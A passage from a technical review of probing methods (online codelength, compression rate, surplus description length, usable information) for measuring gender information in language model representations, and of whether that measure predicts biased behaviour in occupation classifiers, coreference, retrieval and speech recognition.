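Voita and Titov conclude that codelength makes it unnecessary to search for the right probe settings. The real tags had a shorter code than the random tags in all ten versions of their probe, but the size of the difference depended on the probe. On layer 0, the online code for the real tags stayed between 163 and 173 kilobits, while the code for the random tags ranged from 275 to 438 kilobits. The random tags took 1.7 times as many bits as the real ones with one probe and 2.7 times as many with another.

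All ten versions were also MLPs, trained with the same method. A linear probe can give a completely different result. In the earlier example, women's vectors are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and men's are $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. If all four are equally common, logistic regression can do no better than output 0.5 every time, so encoding each label takes one bit and the compression rate is 1. An MLP can learn the pattern and then encode the labels in almost no bits. A low rate from a linear probe therefore means that gender is hard to extract linearly, but a more flexible probe might still extract it easily.

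Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, see this dependence on the choice of probe as a weakness of all such measures, including their own. They suggest running several kinds of probe and combining them, for example with the switching method of Blier and Ollivier.

More recent work does search for good settings. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, probed a forecasting model from Amazon to see whether its vectors encode the frequency of a wave. They used software that tried 100 combinations of settings to find the shortest total code. A search like this can inflate accuracy if the researcher uses the same data to choose the settings and to report the result. With codelength, it is easy to calculate how many bits the search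 adds. Pagani and colleagues tuned eight settings, and Alice could send Bob the chosen values as eight 32-bit numbers, or 256 bits. That is negligible for a dataset of 100,000 biographies, but for 1,000 biographies it could exceed the rest of the message.

They also changed the online code to keep updating a single probe as new data arrived, instead of training a new one for each block. They mixed in older examples so that the probe would stay accurate on them. Updating one probe takes less computation, but the method adds settings that affect the codelength, such as how many older examples to mix in.

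### The first block limits the rate

In the worked example, the first block of 100 labels limited the compression rate to 10. In general, the total is at least $t_1 \log_2 K$ bits even if all later labels cost nothing, so

$$\text{compression rate} \leq \frac{n \log_2 K}{t_1 \log_2 K} = \frac{n}{t_1}.$$

If the first block contains 2 percent of the data, the compression rate cannot exceed 50. Voita and Titov's first block contains 0.1 percent, so their maximum is 1,000.

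The size of the first block affects the compression rate even when the rate is well below its ceiling. Suppose there are 100,000 biographies, and each label takes 0.04 bits to encode once the probe has been trained on 2,000 of them. With a first block of 2,000, the total is 2,000 + 98,000 × 0.04 = 5,920 bits, a compression rate of 16.9. If the first block has only 100 labels, and the next 1,900 take 0.5 bits each on average, the total is 100 + 950 + 3,920 = 4,970 bits, a rate of 20.1. The representation and the final probe are identical in both cases.

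Some published compression rates for gender are above 20, high enough for the first block to matter. A rate of 23 corresponds to 0.043 bits per label. If the first block held 2 percent of the data, it would account for 0.02 of those bits, almost half of the code length.

A very small first block causes a different problem when there is little data. With 1,000 biographies, 0.1 percent is a single biography, so the first probe is trained on only one gender and may predict it with great confidence. Voita and Titov's smallest task had 6,851 training examples and 19 possible labels, and its first block held about seven examples. On layer 0, the online code was 38 percent longer than the variational code for this task, but 4 percent shorter for parts of speech, which had about two million training examples. Poor early probes probably explain part of this difference, though the tasks differ in other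 ways too.

### Unbalanced labels

As noted earlier, unbalanced labels alone can raise the rate above 1, and the effect can be considerable. If 80 percent of the biographies are about men, a probe that ignores the vectors can give "man" a probability of 0.8 every time. The average cost per label is then the entropy of the labels,

$$H(y) = -0.8 \log_2 0.8 - 0.2 \log_2 0.2 = 0.722 \text{ bits},$$

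and the compression rate is 1/0.722 = 1.39.

The effect grows with the gender imbalance. Only 14.6 percent of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' dataset are women, so a probe that ignored the vectors would reach a compression rate of 1.67.

The simplest correction is to compare the measured codelength with that of a code that uses the proportions of the labels but not the vectors. Voita and Titov mention this as a second trivial code. The corrected rate is $n H(y)/L$. On data with an 80/20 split, a code of 0.5 bits per label has an ordinary rate of 2.0 but a corrected rate of 1.44. Balancing the data, as Orgad and colleagues did with the biographies, makes the two rates equal.

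Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, made a similar correction to a related measure. They tested methods that highlight the words a language model used to produce its answer. They tried to predict from the scores of the five most important words whether the model had taken its answer from the supplied text or from memory. They then divided the estimated mutual information by $H(y)$, which gives the share of the uncertainty about the labels that the scores remove. In the 80/20 example, a code of 0.5 bits per label removes (0.722 − 0.5)/0.722 = 31 percent of the uncertainty.

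Sun and colleagues also report the online codelength in bits per example, because estimates of mutual information can overfit. The two measures showed similar trends. But the codelength has no correction for class balance, so unbalanced labels would look easier to predict than balanced ones.

### Rates and bits per label

With two genders, the number of bits per label is 1 divided by the compression rate. The table shows how much the saving behind a one-point difference in rate varies:

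| Rates | Bits per label | Difference in bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.000 and 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.250 and 0.200 | 0.050 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.100 and 0.091 | 0.009 |
| 20 and 21 | 0.050 and 0.048 | 0.002 |

Increasing the compression rate from 1 to 2 saves about 200 times as many bits as increasing it from 20 to 21. A debiasing method that lowers the rate by 1 has therefore changed very little if the rate started at 21, but has removed everything the probe could use if it started at 2.

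Compression rate is inversely proportional to code length, so averaging rates gives a different result from averaging code lengths. If two training runs have rates of 2 and 10, their mean rate is 6, but their codes average 0.3 bits per label, which corresponds to a rate of 3.3. A few models with very high rates can also dominate a correlation calculated from rates, but they matter much less in one calculated from bits per label.

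Pagani and colleagues avoid this with a measure called space saving, $1 - L/L_{\text{uniform}}$. It is 0 when the code is as long as the uniform code and approaches 1 as the code gets shorter. Compression rates of 4 and 5 become 0.75 and 0.80, and rates of 20 and 21 become 0.950 and 0.952. When they gave every example its own random label, the space saving was zero or negative, as expected.

In their experiment, accuracy and codelength gave much the same results. Accuracy and space saving were both close to perfect in the four main blocks of the model's decoder, the part that produces its forecasts. Both were lower at the output layer, where accuracy averaged 95.7 percent and varied with the frequency range in the same way as space saving. Measuring codelength took extra effort but seems to have changed few conclusions.

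Readers also need to check which codelength is the numerator in a paper's compression ratio. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define compression as the online codelength divided by the uniform one, yet they report a value of 23.08 for the last layer of the larger BERT and take it as a sign of strong gender encoding. By their formula, the online code would be 23 times as long as the code for uniform guessing. Their results make sense only as the uniform codelength divided by the online one, which is the usual compression rate, so the mistake is probably only in the formula.

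### Dependence on the amount of data

Whitney and colleagues make the more basic objection that codelength can rank two representations differently depending on how many labelled examples the researcher has. They plot a probe's loss on new data against the number of training examples. Validation loss, a close relative of accuracy, is the height of this curve at one point. Mutual information depends on the height the curve would approach with unlimited data and a sufficiently powerful probe. Codelength is the area under the curve up to $n$ examples, so it depends on $n$.

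They illustrate the problem with an artificial task. Suppose each text is a string of 100 random bits, and its label is "woman" if a certain hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of 1s. One representation is a single bit that matches the label 90 percent of the time, and the other is the original string. A probe trained on the single bit reaches 90 percent accuracy almost immediately but never improves. A probe trained on the string does no better than chance until it has seen about 100 examples, after which it can identify the subset by solving a system of equations and is always right.

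| Number of examples | Codelength with the single bit | Codelength with the full string |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 bits | about 100 bits |
| 213 | 100 bits | about 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 469 bits | about 100 bits |

The single bit has the shorter code up to about 213 examples, and the string does after that. The string's probe becomes the more accurate one earlier, at about 100 examples. Between those points, the two measures disagree about which representation is better, and neither is wrong. The string gives a better probe by then, but the bits this has saved don't yet make up for the extra bits used while learning it.

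The same reversal occurred with ELMo. With 461 words labelled by part of speech, layer 0 had the shortest code, 12 percent shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 words, layer 0's code was 76 percent longer than layer 1's. Layer 1 had the lowest validation loss both times, though with the small dataset the difference was slight (0.74 against 0.75 for layer 0). Codelength was therefore less stable than validation loss in this experiment. On a smaller task with images of digits, the top-ranked representation changed under both measures as the data grew.

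The compression rate doesn't solve the problem, even though it adjusts for the number of labels. In the worked example with 1,000 biographies, the rate was 4.55 for representation A and 2.70 for representation B. Suppose the researcher adds 9,000 biographies, and each new label still takes 0.10 bits with either representation. The total code lengths are then 1,120 and 1,270 bits, and the rates are 8.93 and 7.87. As more data is added, both rates approach 10, because the bits due to learning become a smaller share of the code and the rate increasingly reflects only the final loss.

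Gender compression on a large set of biographies cannot safely be compared with compression on a few thousand WinoBias sentences. Comparing several models on the same texts, in the same order, is much safer, but the ranking applies only to that amount of data.

### Measures that do not depend on dataset size

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the quality of the probe instead of the amount of data. The researcher first chooses a loss $\varepsilon$ that counts as good enough. Surplus description length is then the number of bits spent above that level while the probe is learning:

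$$\text{surplus} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\left(0,\; L_i - \varepsilon\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $i$ examples. With $\varepsilon = 0.10$ bits, the surplus in the worked example equals the probe part calculated earlier, 120 bits for A and 270 for B. It remains the same after the 9,000 extra biographies, because the probes have already reached the threshold.

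Their second measure, sample complexity, is the number of examples the probe needs to reach the threshold. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.20 bits, a probe trained on 200 biographies reaches the threshold with A. With B, 200 biographies are too few, but 400 are enough.

Both measures also show when there is too little data to draw a conclusion, whereas ordinary codelength produces a ranking regardless. With 461 words, no layer of ELMo reached the chosen threshold, so the method gave only lower bounds. With 474,838 words, layer 1 reached it using about half of them, layer 2 needed all of them, and layer 0 still fell short.

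The weak point is the choice of $\varepsilon$. If it is lower than the loss any probe can achieve, the surplus grows without limit, and two reasonable thresholds can rank representations differently. In the example with random strings, the single bit scores better under a threshold that accepts 90 percent accuracy, and the full string scores better under a stricter one. For occupation classifiers, it isn't obvious how well someone must be able to predict gender before the representation becomes a problem. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the original data and using its loss as the threshold, which would at least give different studies of the same texts a common standard.

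### Can a representation hold more than its text?

Pimentel and colleagues argue that probing should aim to estimate mutual information, which they consider the natural meaning of "how much information a representation contains." A probe's loss gives a lower bound on mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex, and need not worry that it might "learn the task" itself.

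They then prove that this quantity gives no information about the network. Let $S$ be a text, $T$ the label, and $R$ the vectors that BERT computes from $S$.

1. BERT computes $R$ from $S$ alone, so $R$ cannot contain more information about $T$ than $S$ does: $I(T;R) \leq I(T;S)$.
2. If BERT never gives two different texts the same vectors, someone could in principle reconstruct $S$ from $R$. This means that $R$ cannot contain less information either: $I(T;R) \geq I(T;S)$.
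3. The two quantities are therefore equal.

The assumption in the second step is plausible. A text of 128 tokens from BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 takes at most about 1,900 bits to specify, while a single vector of 768 numbers, at 32 bits each, can hold 24,576 bits. An untrained network would presumably satisfy the assumption too. In that case, if a biography contains "she", the vectors of a trained and an untrained network hold exactly the same amount of information about gender. By this standard, the amount of gender information a model has stored is just the amount in the text.

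The proof is sound, but it assumes a perfect probe, and real probes fell far short of that in experiments by Pimentel and colleagues. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors, on parts of speech in eleven languages. For every estimate they trained 50 MLP probes and kept the best. In six of the languages, including Finnish and Turkish, they recovered no more information from BERT than from fastText, and in Turkish they recovered 0.13 bits per word less. If the proof's assumption holds, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than fastText's, because they identify the word and also reflect its context. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data. Even an estimate meant to capture all the information therefore depended on how easily a probe could learn to extract it.

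Codelength answers the objection because it directly measures how easy information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues, citing Voita and Titov, accept that a network may make information easier to extract. They end by urging researchers to study ease of extraction instead of the amount of information.

The choice of measure, like the choice between simple and powerful probes, therefore depends on whether researchers want to know if gender can be recovered from the vectors at all or how easily a classifier would learn to predict it.

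### Usable information

A third option lies between mutual information and codelength. Whitney and colleagues and Pimentel and colleagues both mention the work of Xu and colleagues, who in 2020 defined the information that is usable by a limited set of probes. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of allowed probes, for instance all linear ones, the usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid x).$$

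Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid x)$ is the lowest expected loss, in bits, that any probe in the set achieves with the vectors, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y)$ is the lowest loss without them. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible probe, the result is ordinary mutual information.

In the example with two vectors for women and two for men, the usable information is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for MLPs. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes a text, and in this sense the network can make gender more available than it was in the text. For example, a layer that computes the two hidden units described earlier raises the usable information for linear probes from 0 to 1 bit.

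Usable information depends only on the best probe in the set, while codelength also depends on how many examples it takes to find that probe. If the lowest loss that the allowed probes can reach in the worked example is 0.10 bits per label, representations A and B both have 0.90 bits of usable information per label. Their compression rates on 1,000 biographies still differ, because a probe needs more examples to learn from B.

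## Whether gender compression predicts biased behaviour

A job applicant is affected by the decisions a system bases on a network's vectors, but the compression rate describes only the vectors. The two may be related, because during training a network tends to rely on whatever feature is easiest to extract and gives mostly correct answers. *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) uses the mathematician Mary Somerville as an example. If gender is easier to extract than profession, a model may learn to recognise mathematicians partly by their being men, which leads to few mistakes in training because few of the mathematicians in the data are women.

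To test whether gender compression predicts biased behaviour, Orgad and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on original and debiased data. They then measured how easily a probe could extract gender from each version and compared this with how biased that version's predictions were.

### Four ways to train an occupation classifier

For occupation prediction, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on four versions of the Bias in Bios training data: original, subsampled, oversampled and scrubbed. They subsampled by dropping biographies until every occupation had as many women as men, and oversampled by repeating biographies of the smaller group to reach the same balance. They trained ten models on each version, with different random seeds, for 40 in total.

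The researchers measured gender compression with a linear probe and the online code, on test biographies with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The first block held 2 percent of the data, so no compression rate could exceed 50. For the models trained on scrubbed biographies, the probe apparently also received scrubbed biographies. If so, part of the low compression rate for these models reflects missing gender cues in the texts rather than a change in the network.

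They measured the bias of the predictions in nine ways. Three of these appear in the table below:

- **TPR correlation** is the correlation, across occupations, between the true-positive-rate gap and the share of women in the occupation. It is high if the classifier recognises women best in occupations where they are common.
- **TPR sum** adds up the absolute sizes of the gaps for all 28 occupations. A sum of 2.39 means an average gap of 8.5 percentage points.
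- **Sufficiency gap** concerns people who receive the same prediction. It is large if, for example, the women whom the classifier labels as teachers differ from the men with that label in how often they really are teachers.

The table gives averages over the seeds. The number before each arrow is for the fine-tuned model, and the number after it comes from a second experiment in which Orgad and colleagues replaced the model's output layer.

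| Training data | Compression rate | TPR correlation | TPR sum | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 2.39 → 2.48 | 9.45 → 9.70 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 2.15 → 2.59 | 8.32 → 10.91 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 1.60 → 2.16 | 1.22 → 8.37 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 2.02 → 1.99 | 4.93 → 5.24 |

In the fine-tuned models, compression predicted bias poorly. Subsampling produced by far the least biased predictions, yet gender was almost as easy to extract as without debiasing. Scrubbing made gender much harder to extract but reduced bias less. Oversampling slightly reduced all three bias measures but doubled the compression rate. Accuracy varied little, with the models predicting between 85.1 and 86.1 percent of occupations correctly, and subsampling did as well as training on the original data.

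### Superficial debiasing

Orgad and colleagues suspected that subsampling had changed only the output layer, which turns RoBERTa's vector into a prediction. In the subsampled data, gender doesn't help predict occupation, so training wouldn't lead the output layer to use it, even if the vectors still contained it. To test this, they froze each fine-tuned RoBERTa, discarded its output layer and trained a new one on the original, unbalanced biographies.

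Most of the bias came back in the subsampled models. Their TPR correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.70, close to the 0.78 of models that had never been debiased, and their sufficiency gap rose from 1.22 to 8.37. The scrubbed models hardly changed. The oversampled models had seemed slightly less biased than models trained only on the original data, but they ended up more biased on all three measures.

(The paper's summary table gives much lower sufficiency gaps for the retrained subsampled and scrubbed models, 1.32 and 0.81. These seem to be errors, since they conflict with the detailed results in the appendix and with the paper's own statement that bias returned in every model.)

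Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. The predictions look fair, but gender remains easy to extract and the bias is easy to restore. Companies often reuse a fine-tuned model for a new task with a new output layer. A developer who relied on the fair predictions of a model fine-tuned on subsampled data could bring the bias back by training that layer on ordinary data.

After retraining, two of the three bias measures, the TPR sum and the sufficiency gap, rise in the same order as the compression rate, from scrubbed to subsampled to original to oversampled models. TPR correlation follows the same order except that the scrubbed and subsampled models swap places, and their correlations differ by only 0.01.

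### One set of vectors, four levels of bias

Another experiment shows more clearly why compression can't predict a finished system's behaviour. Orgad and colleagues froze the pretrained RoBERTa before any fine-tuning, when its gender compression rate was 10.12, and trained only an output layer on each of the four versions of the data.

| Data for the output layer | Compression rate | TPR correlation | Sufficiency gap | Accuracy |
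|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.12 | 0.84 | 12.02 | 82.4% |
| Oversampled | 10.12 | 0.44 | 2.11 | 81.5% |
| Subsampled | 10.12 | 0.16 | 1.48 | 83.1% |
| Scrubbed | 10.12 | 0.81 | 13.80 | 80.7% |

Every row has the same compression rate because the network is the same, but the TPR correlation ranges from 0.16 to 0.84. An auditor could not tell from the compression rate alone which of these systems was heavily biased.

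The first row also supports the link between compression and the bias that a new output layer can acquire. The pretrained model has a higher compression rate than any group of fine-tuned models, and an output layer trained on its vectors with the original data had a larger sufficiency gap (12.02) and TPR sum (3.09) than any trained on theirs. With this model included, five models rank in the same order by compression as by either measure. Two unrelated rankings of five items would agree completely with a probability of 1 in 120. This probability somewhat overstates the evidence, because other measures don't fit as well. For example, the sum of false-positive-rate gaps is larger for the retrained subsampled models than for the original and oversampled ones.

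Compression therefore seems to be a better indicator of how biased a classifier could become if someone trained it on biased data than of how biased an existing classifier is.

### Coreference resolution

For their other task, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for coreference resolution and tested it on WinoBias. They debiased the training data by anonymisation, which removes names, and by counterfactual augmentation, which adds a copy of each text with the men changed to women. The bias measure in the next table is the F1 score on pro-stereotypical sentences minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones. Arrows again show the effect of retraining the output layer on the original data.

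| Training data | Compression rate | F1 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.6 → 6.1 |
| Anonymised | 2.07 | 7.3 → 7.4 |
| Augmented | 1.50 | 2.3 → 3.7 |
| Anonymised and augmented | 1.54 | 2.4 → 2.9 |

Here compression tracks bias even before retraining, since augmentation lowered both and anonymisation alone lowered neither. The augmented models also kept more than half of their improvement after retraining, so their debiasing was more than superficial. They did slightly better on ordinary coreference too, with an F1 score of 77.2 on a standard test set against 76.4 for the original models.

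The results may differ between the tasks because augmentation changes the text the model reads, whereas subsampling only changes how often each kind of biography occurs. However, scrubbing also changes the text, and it reduced compression far more than it reduced the TPR correlation. The probe's labels also differ. On WinoBias it predicts stereotypes, which are almost the same thing as the bias being tested, but on biographies it predicts gender, which an occupation classifier may or may not use.

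### Correlations across models

Orgad and colleagues also fitted a straight line between compression and each bias measure across all the models. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in bias that the line accounts for. It is 0 if the line does not help predict bias and 1 if all the models lie exactly on the line. "Sum" and "correlation" mean the same as they do for the true-positive rate.

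| Bias measure | Occupation, fine-tuned | Occupation, retrained | Coreference, fine-tuned | Coreference, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 gap | – | – | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| True-positive rate, sum | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| True-positive rate, correlation | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| False-positive rate, sum | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| False-positive rate, correlation | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
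| Precision, sum | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Precision, correlation | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Independence | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Separation | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Sufficiency | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Independence compares the predictions for women and men regardless of their real occupations, and separation compares them among people with the same real occupation.

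In occupation prediction, compression explains little of the variation in most bias measures before retraining, and more afterwards. Much of this change comes from the subsampled models, which had fairly high compression but little bias until retraining brought the bias back. Even after retraining, compression explains more than half of the variation in only one of the nine measures.

In coreference resolution, compression accounts for 71 to 84 percent of the variation in every measure except those based on a correlation with the share of women. Orgad and colleagues attribute this exception to the source of the figures for that share. For biographies they counted the women in the training data, but for WinoBias they used US labour statistics, which may differ from the model's training data. When they used labour statistics for the biographies too, the relationship between compression and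 the TPR correlation disappeared. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means that a seemingly minor choice of statistics can decide whether compression predicts bias.

### The failure of CEAT

The other measure in these experiments was the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). It is based on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), an older test for static word vectors that measures whether one group of words lies closer to men's names and another closer to women's. CEAT adapts this to BERT-like models by repeating the test with each word's vectors from many sentences and combining the results. Orgad and colleagues used words about careers, such as "executive", and about family, such as "parents", with 10,000 Reddit sentences per word.

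CEAT's average effect size did not differ significantly between the occupation models. It was 0.22 for the original and subsampled models, 0.23 for the scrubbed ones and 0.29 for the oversampled ones. For these models, the $R^2$ between CEAT and the bias measures never exceeded 0.08. In coreference resolution, $R^2$ reached 0.36 before retraining but fell to about 0.01 or less afterwards.

Compression clearly predicted biased behaviour better than CEAT did, but the comparison was uneven. Orgad and colleagues measured compression and prediction bias on the same biographies and WinoBias sentences, whereas CEAT used Reddit comments and a different kind of stereotype. They acknowledge that these differences may explain part of CEAT's failure.

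In a follow-up, Orgad and Belinkov measured the occupation models' gender compression on WinoBias instead of on biographies. The $R^2$ between compression and the sufficiency gap fell from 0.567 to 0.025, and the correlations with the other bias measures vanished too. Changing the dataset also changed the label, from a real person's gender to an occupation's stereotype, so it's unclear which change was responsible. In either case, a single compression rate can't serve as a general bias score for a model.

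This limits one of the uses Orgad and colleagues suggest for compression, which is to check debiasing when there is little or no test data. Measuring compression in a way that predicts bias requires gender labels for texts from the task itself. If those texts also have correct answers for the task, a researcher could measure biased predictions directly. Compression would still be useful then, because it can indicate that the bias may return.

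Orgad and Belinkov also found that the sufficiency gap, which had the highest $R^2$ with compression in occupation prediction, depends heavily on the test data. For the same kind of classifier, it was 1.94 on the original test biographies, 0.74 after oversampling them and 9.15 after subsampling them. Its value can therefore change almost fivefold without any change in the model.

### How strong the evidence is

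The forty models per task come from only four training strategies, and in coreference resolution they form two clusters, one with augmentation and one without. If compression and the F1 gap were unrelated among models trained with the same strategy, the published averages and standard deviations would still produce an $R^2$ of about 0.79, compared with the reported 0.82. Nearly all of the correlation therefore comes from differences between strategies. It shows that augmentation lowers both compression and bias, but hardly tests whether compression can identify the more biased of two models trained in the same way.

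The compression rate also varied widely with the random seed in occupation prediction. Its standard deviation was 1.24 for the original models, 1.52 for the subsampled ones and 2.35 for the oversampled ones. The averages for the original and subsampled models, 4.12 and 3.57, differ by less than half a standard deviation, so a developer with one model of each kind could easily find a higher compression rate in the subsampled one. Only the scrubbed models gave consistent results, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

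Using the compression rate instead of bits per label gives the oversampled models extra influence on the $R^2$ values. The average rates correspond to roughly 0.12 bits per label with oversampling, 0.24 with the original data, 0.28 with subsampling and 0.59 with scrubbing. The scrubbed models stand out most in bits, while the oversampled models stand out most in rates and also vary the most between seeds. The $R^2$ values could be noticeably different if calculated from bits, but Orgad and colleagues report them only for rates.

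They repeated the occupation experiment with DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and found much weaker correlations:

| Bias measure | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, retrained | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | DeBERTa, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate, sum | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| True-positive rate, correlation | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Separation | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
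| Sufficiency | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Orgad and colleagues emphasise that the pattern is the same, since most values again rise after retraining, which supports their account of superficial debiasing. But even the best value for DeBERTa, 0.25, leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, which is too much to predict an individual model's bias from compression.

The experiment also doesn't show that compression predicts bias better than probe accuracy does. Orgad and colleagues chose compression because accuracy can mislead, but they didn't calculate a correlation between accuracy and bias. They give only two accuracies, for original and scrubbed biographies, and these differ in the same direction as the compression rates. Accuracy might have predicted bias nearly as well, because the biographies were balanced by gender and the probe was linear, which removes two common problems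 with accuracy. The comparison would be easy to run, since every MDL probe also yields an accuracy.

### Do measures of vectors track bias at all?

Earlier evidence was discouraging. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested WEAT on hundreds of models. They trained static word vectors with word2vec and fastText, and used two techniques to make the vectors more or less biased. One technique removed sentences that fitted or contradicted stereotypes, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", from the training text. The other moved the finished vectors closer together or further apart. They then used each set of vectors to train a coreference system or a hate speech detector, and compared that system's bias with the vectors' WEAT score.

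WEAT scores had no consistent relationship with bias in applications across tasks, languages and types of vector. In English coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias for word2vec but none for fastText. In Spanish hate speech detection, it never correlated positively with gender bias, and in one setting the correlation was negative. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues recommend measuring bias in the application itself.

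The survey *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) similarly finds that, for newer language models, existing intrinsic measures often disagree with one another and don't correlate with unfair allocations in downstream tasks.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the WEAT experiments compared measures of different biases. WEAT's standard word lists contrast careers with family, or maths and science with the arts, while WinoBias tests stereotypes about specific occupations. They repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors, using the occupations from WinoBias and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". The rank correlation between WEAT and coreference bias was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the standard lists.

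Katô and Miyao took word lists from the hate speech data, but this did not help. The correlations for gender bias were only between −0.14 and 0.33. The researchers suggest that what WEAT measures closely resembles coreference, where a system links an occupation to a pronoun, but not hate speech detection, because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

The high correlations could also be a result of the experiment's design. Katô and Miyao changed the word lists used to debias the vectors as well as those used to measure them. In the matched experiment, they altered the associations between gender and the WinoBias occupations, then checked the same associations with WEAT and with WinoBias, so both measures were likely to change. That doesn't show that WEAT would detect a bias with some other cause. Even when the vectors had a WEAT score of zero, the system was still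 biased, with an F1 gap of about 10 points.

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 pretrained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They ran CEAT first with pleasant and unpleasant words, then with toxic and non-toxic words to match bias measures that concern toxicity. For gender, the correlation between CEAT and bias in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. But CEAT's correlation with bias in two detectors of toxic or hateful text rose only from −0.12 to 0.04 for one and 0.17 for the other. Matching the measure to the task evidently helps in some cases but doesn't ensure a strong correlation.

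Cao and colleagues compared models that differ in size, design and training data, as an organisation choosing between two products would. Orgad and colleagues compared versions of a single model. They suggest that, of two models, the one with the lower compression rate is probably less biased, but they didn't test this across different models. Differences in architecture could change how easily a linear probe extracts gender without changing how the classifier uses it.

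*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found a similar gap between association and action in prompted language models. Eight models guessed the social status of people from their Chilean surnames, then scored candidates for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid. Versions of each candidate's profile differed only in the surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated people with elite surnames 62 percentage points more likely to be high-status than people with common ones, but the surname had practically no effect on its decisions. Across the eight models, the correlation between status association and biased decisions was 0.20, far from statistically significant.

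This experiment concerned social status and used the models' answers, so it is not direct evidence about gender compression. The correlation was also unlikely to be high, because in five of the eight models the effect on decisions was too small to matter by a threshold Abdullah X had set in advance, which left hardly any bias to predict. The result still shows that a strong association can exist without biased decisions, much as an output layer trained on balanced data can make no use of the gender information in its vectors.

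### Search engines for questions

The *MultiContrievers* study examined gender compression in retrieval models, which turn a question and every document in a collection into vectors, then return the documents whose vectors best match the question's. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues trained 25 such models, each starting from a version of BERT with a different random seed, and excluded one that failed on the test questions. They measured gender compression on Bias in Bios and on Wikipedia articles.

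Across 14 standard test collections, gender compression had little to do with how well the models found the right documents. Four of the correlations were significant, and they ranged from −0.41 to 0.42. However, models with higher gender compression did better on questions that need gender to answer, such as "Who was the first female prime minister of Finland?". Compression made no difference on questions about people that don't specify gender.

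They also found a gap in performance between questions about women and questions about men. To test whether gender information in the vectors caused this gap, they used a linear method to remove as much of that information as they could, which reduced the compression rate to 1.4. Performance on the gendered questions fell by about 5 points, but equally for women and men, so the gap stayed the same. They conclude that the bias comes from the questions or the documents, for example because Wikipedia articles about women may be less informative.

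They describe a rate of 1.4 as almost no gender information, which understates how much remains. That rate corresponds to 0.71 bits per label, so the probe still saved more than a quarter of the bits, and the rate for the scrubbed occupation models was only slightly higher, at 1.70. The remaining information could in principle sustain part of the gap. But if gender in the vectors were the main cause of the gap, such a large reduction should have narrowed it.

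The result is compatible with the occupation experiments. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues report that they replicated those experiments with the same removal method, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. An occupation classifier can use gender as a shortcut where it shouldn't matter. But a model needs gender information to answer a question about the first female prime minister, so it is useful for that information to be easy to extract.

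### Speech recognition

In speech recognition, the relationship may even run the other way. Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, studied Whisper, OpenAI's system for transcribing speech, on recordings in 19 languages from the Common Voice collection. They measured the gender gap as

$$E = 100 \times \frac{\text{error rate for women} - \text{error rate for men}}{\text{error rate for men}}.$$

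If Whisper gets 12 percent of words wrong for women and 10 percent for men, the gap is +20. A negative gap means Whisper transcribes women more accurately. Pitch, speaking rate and vocabulary didn't consistently explain why the gap varied so much between languages, so Attanasio and colleagues trained probes to predict the speaker's gender from Whisper's vectors.

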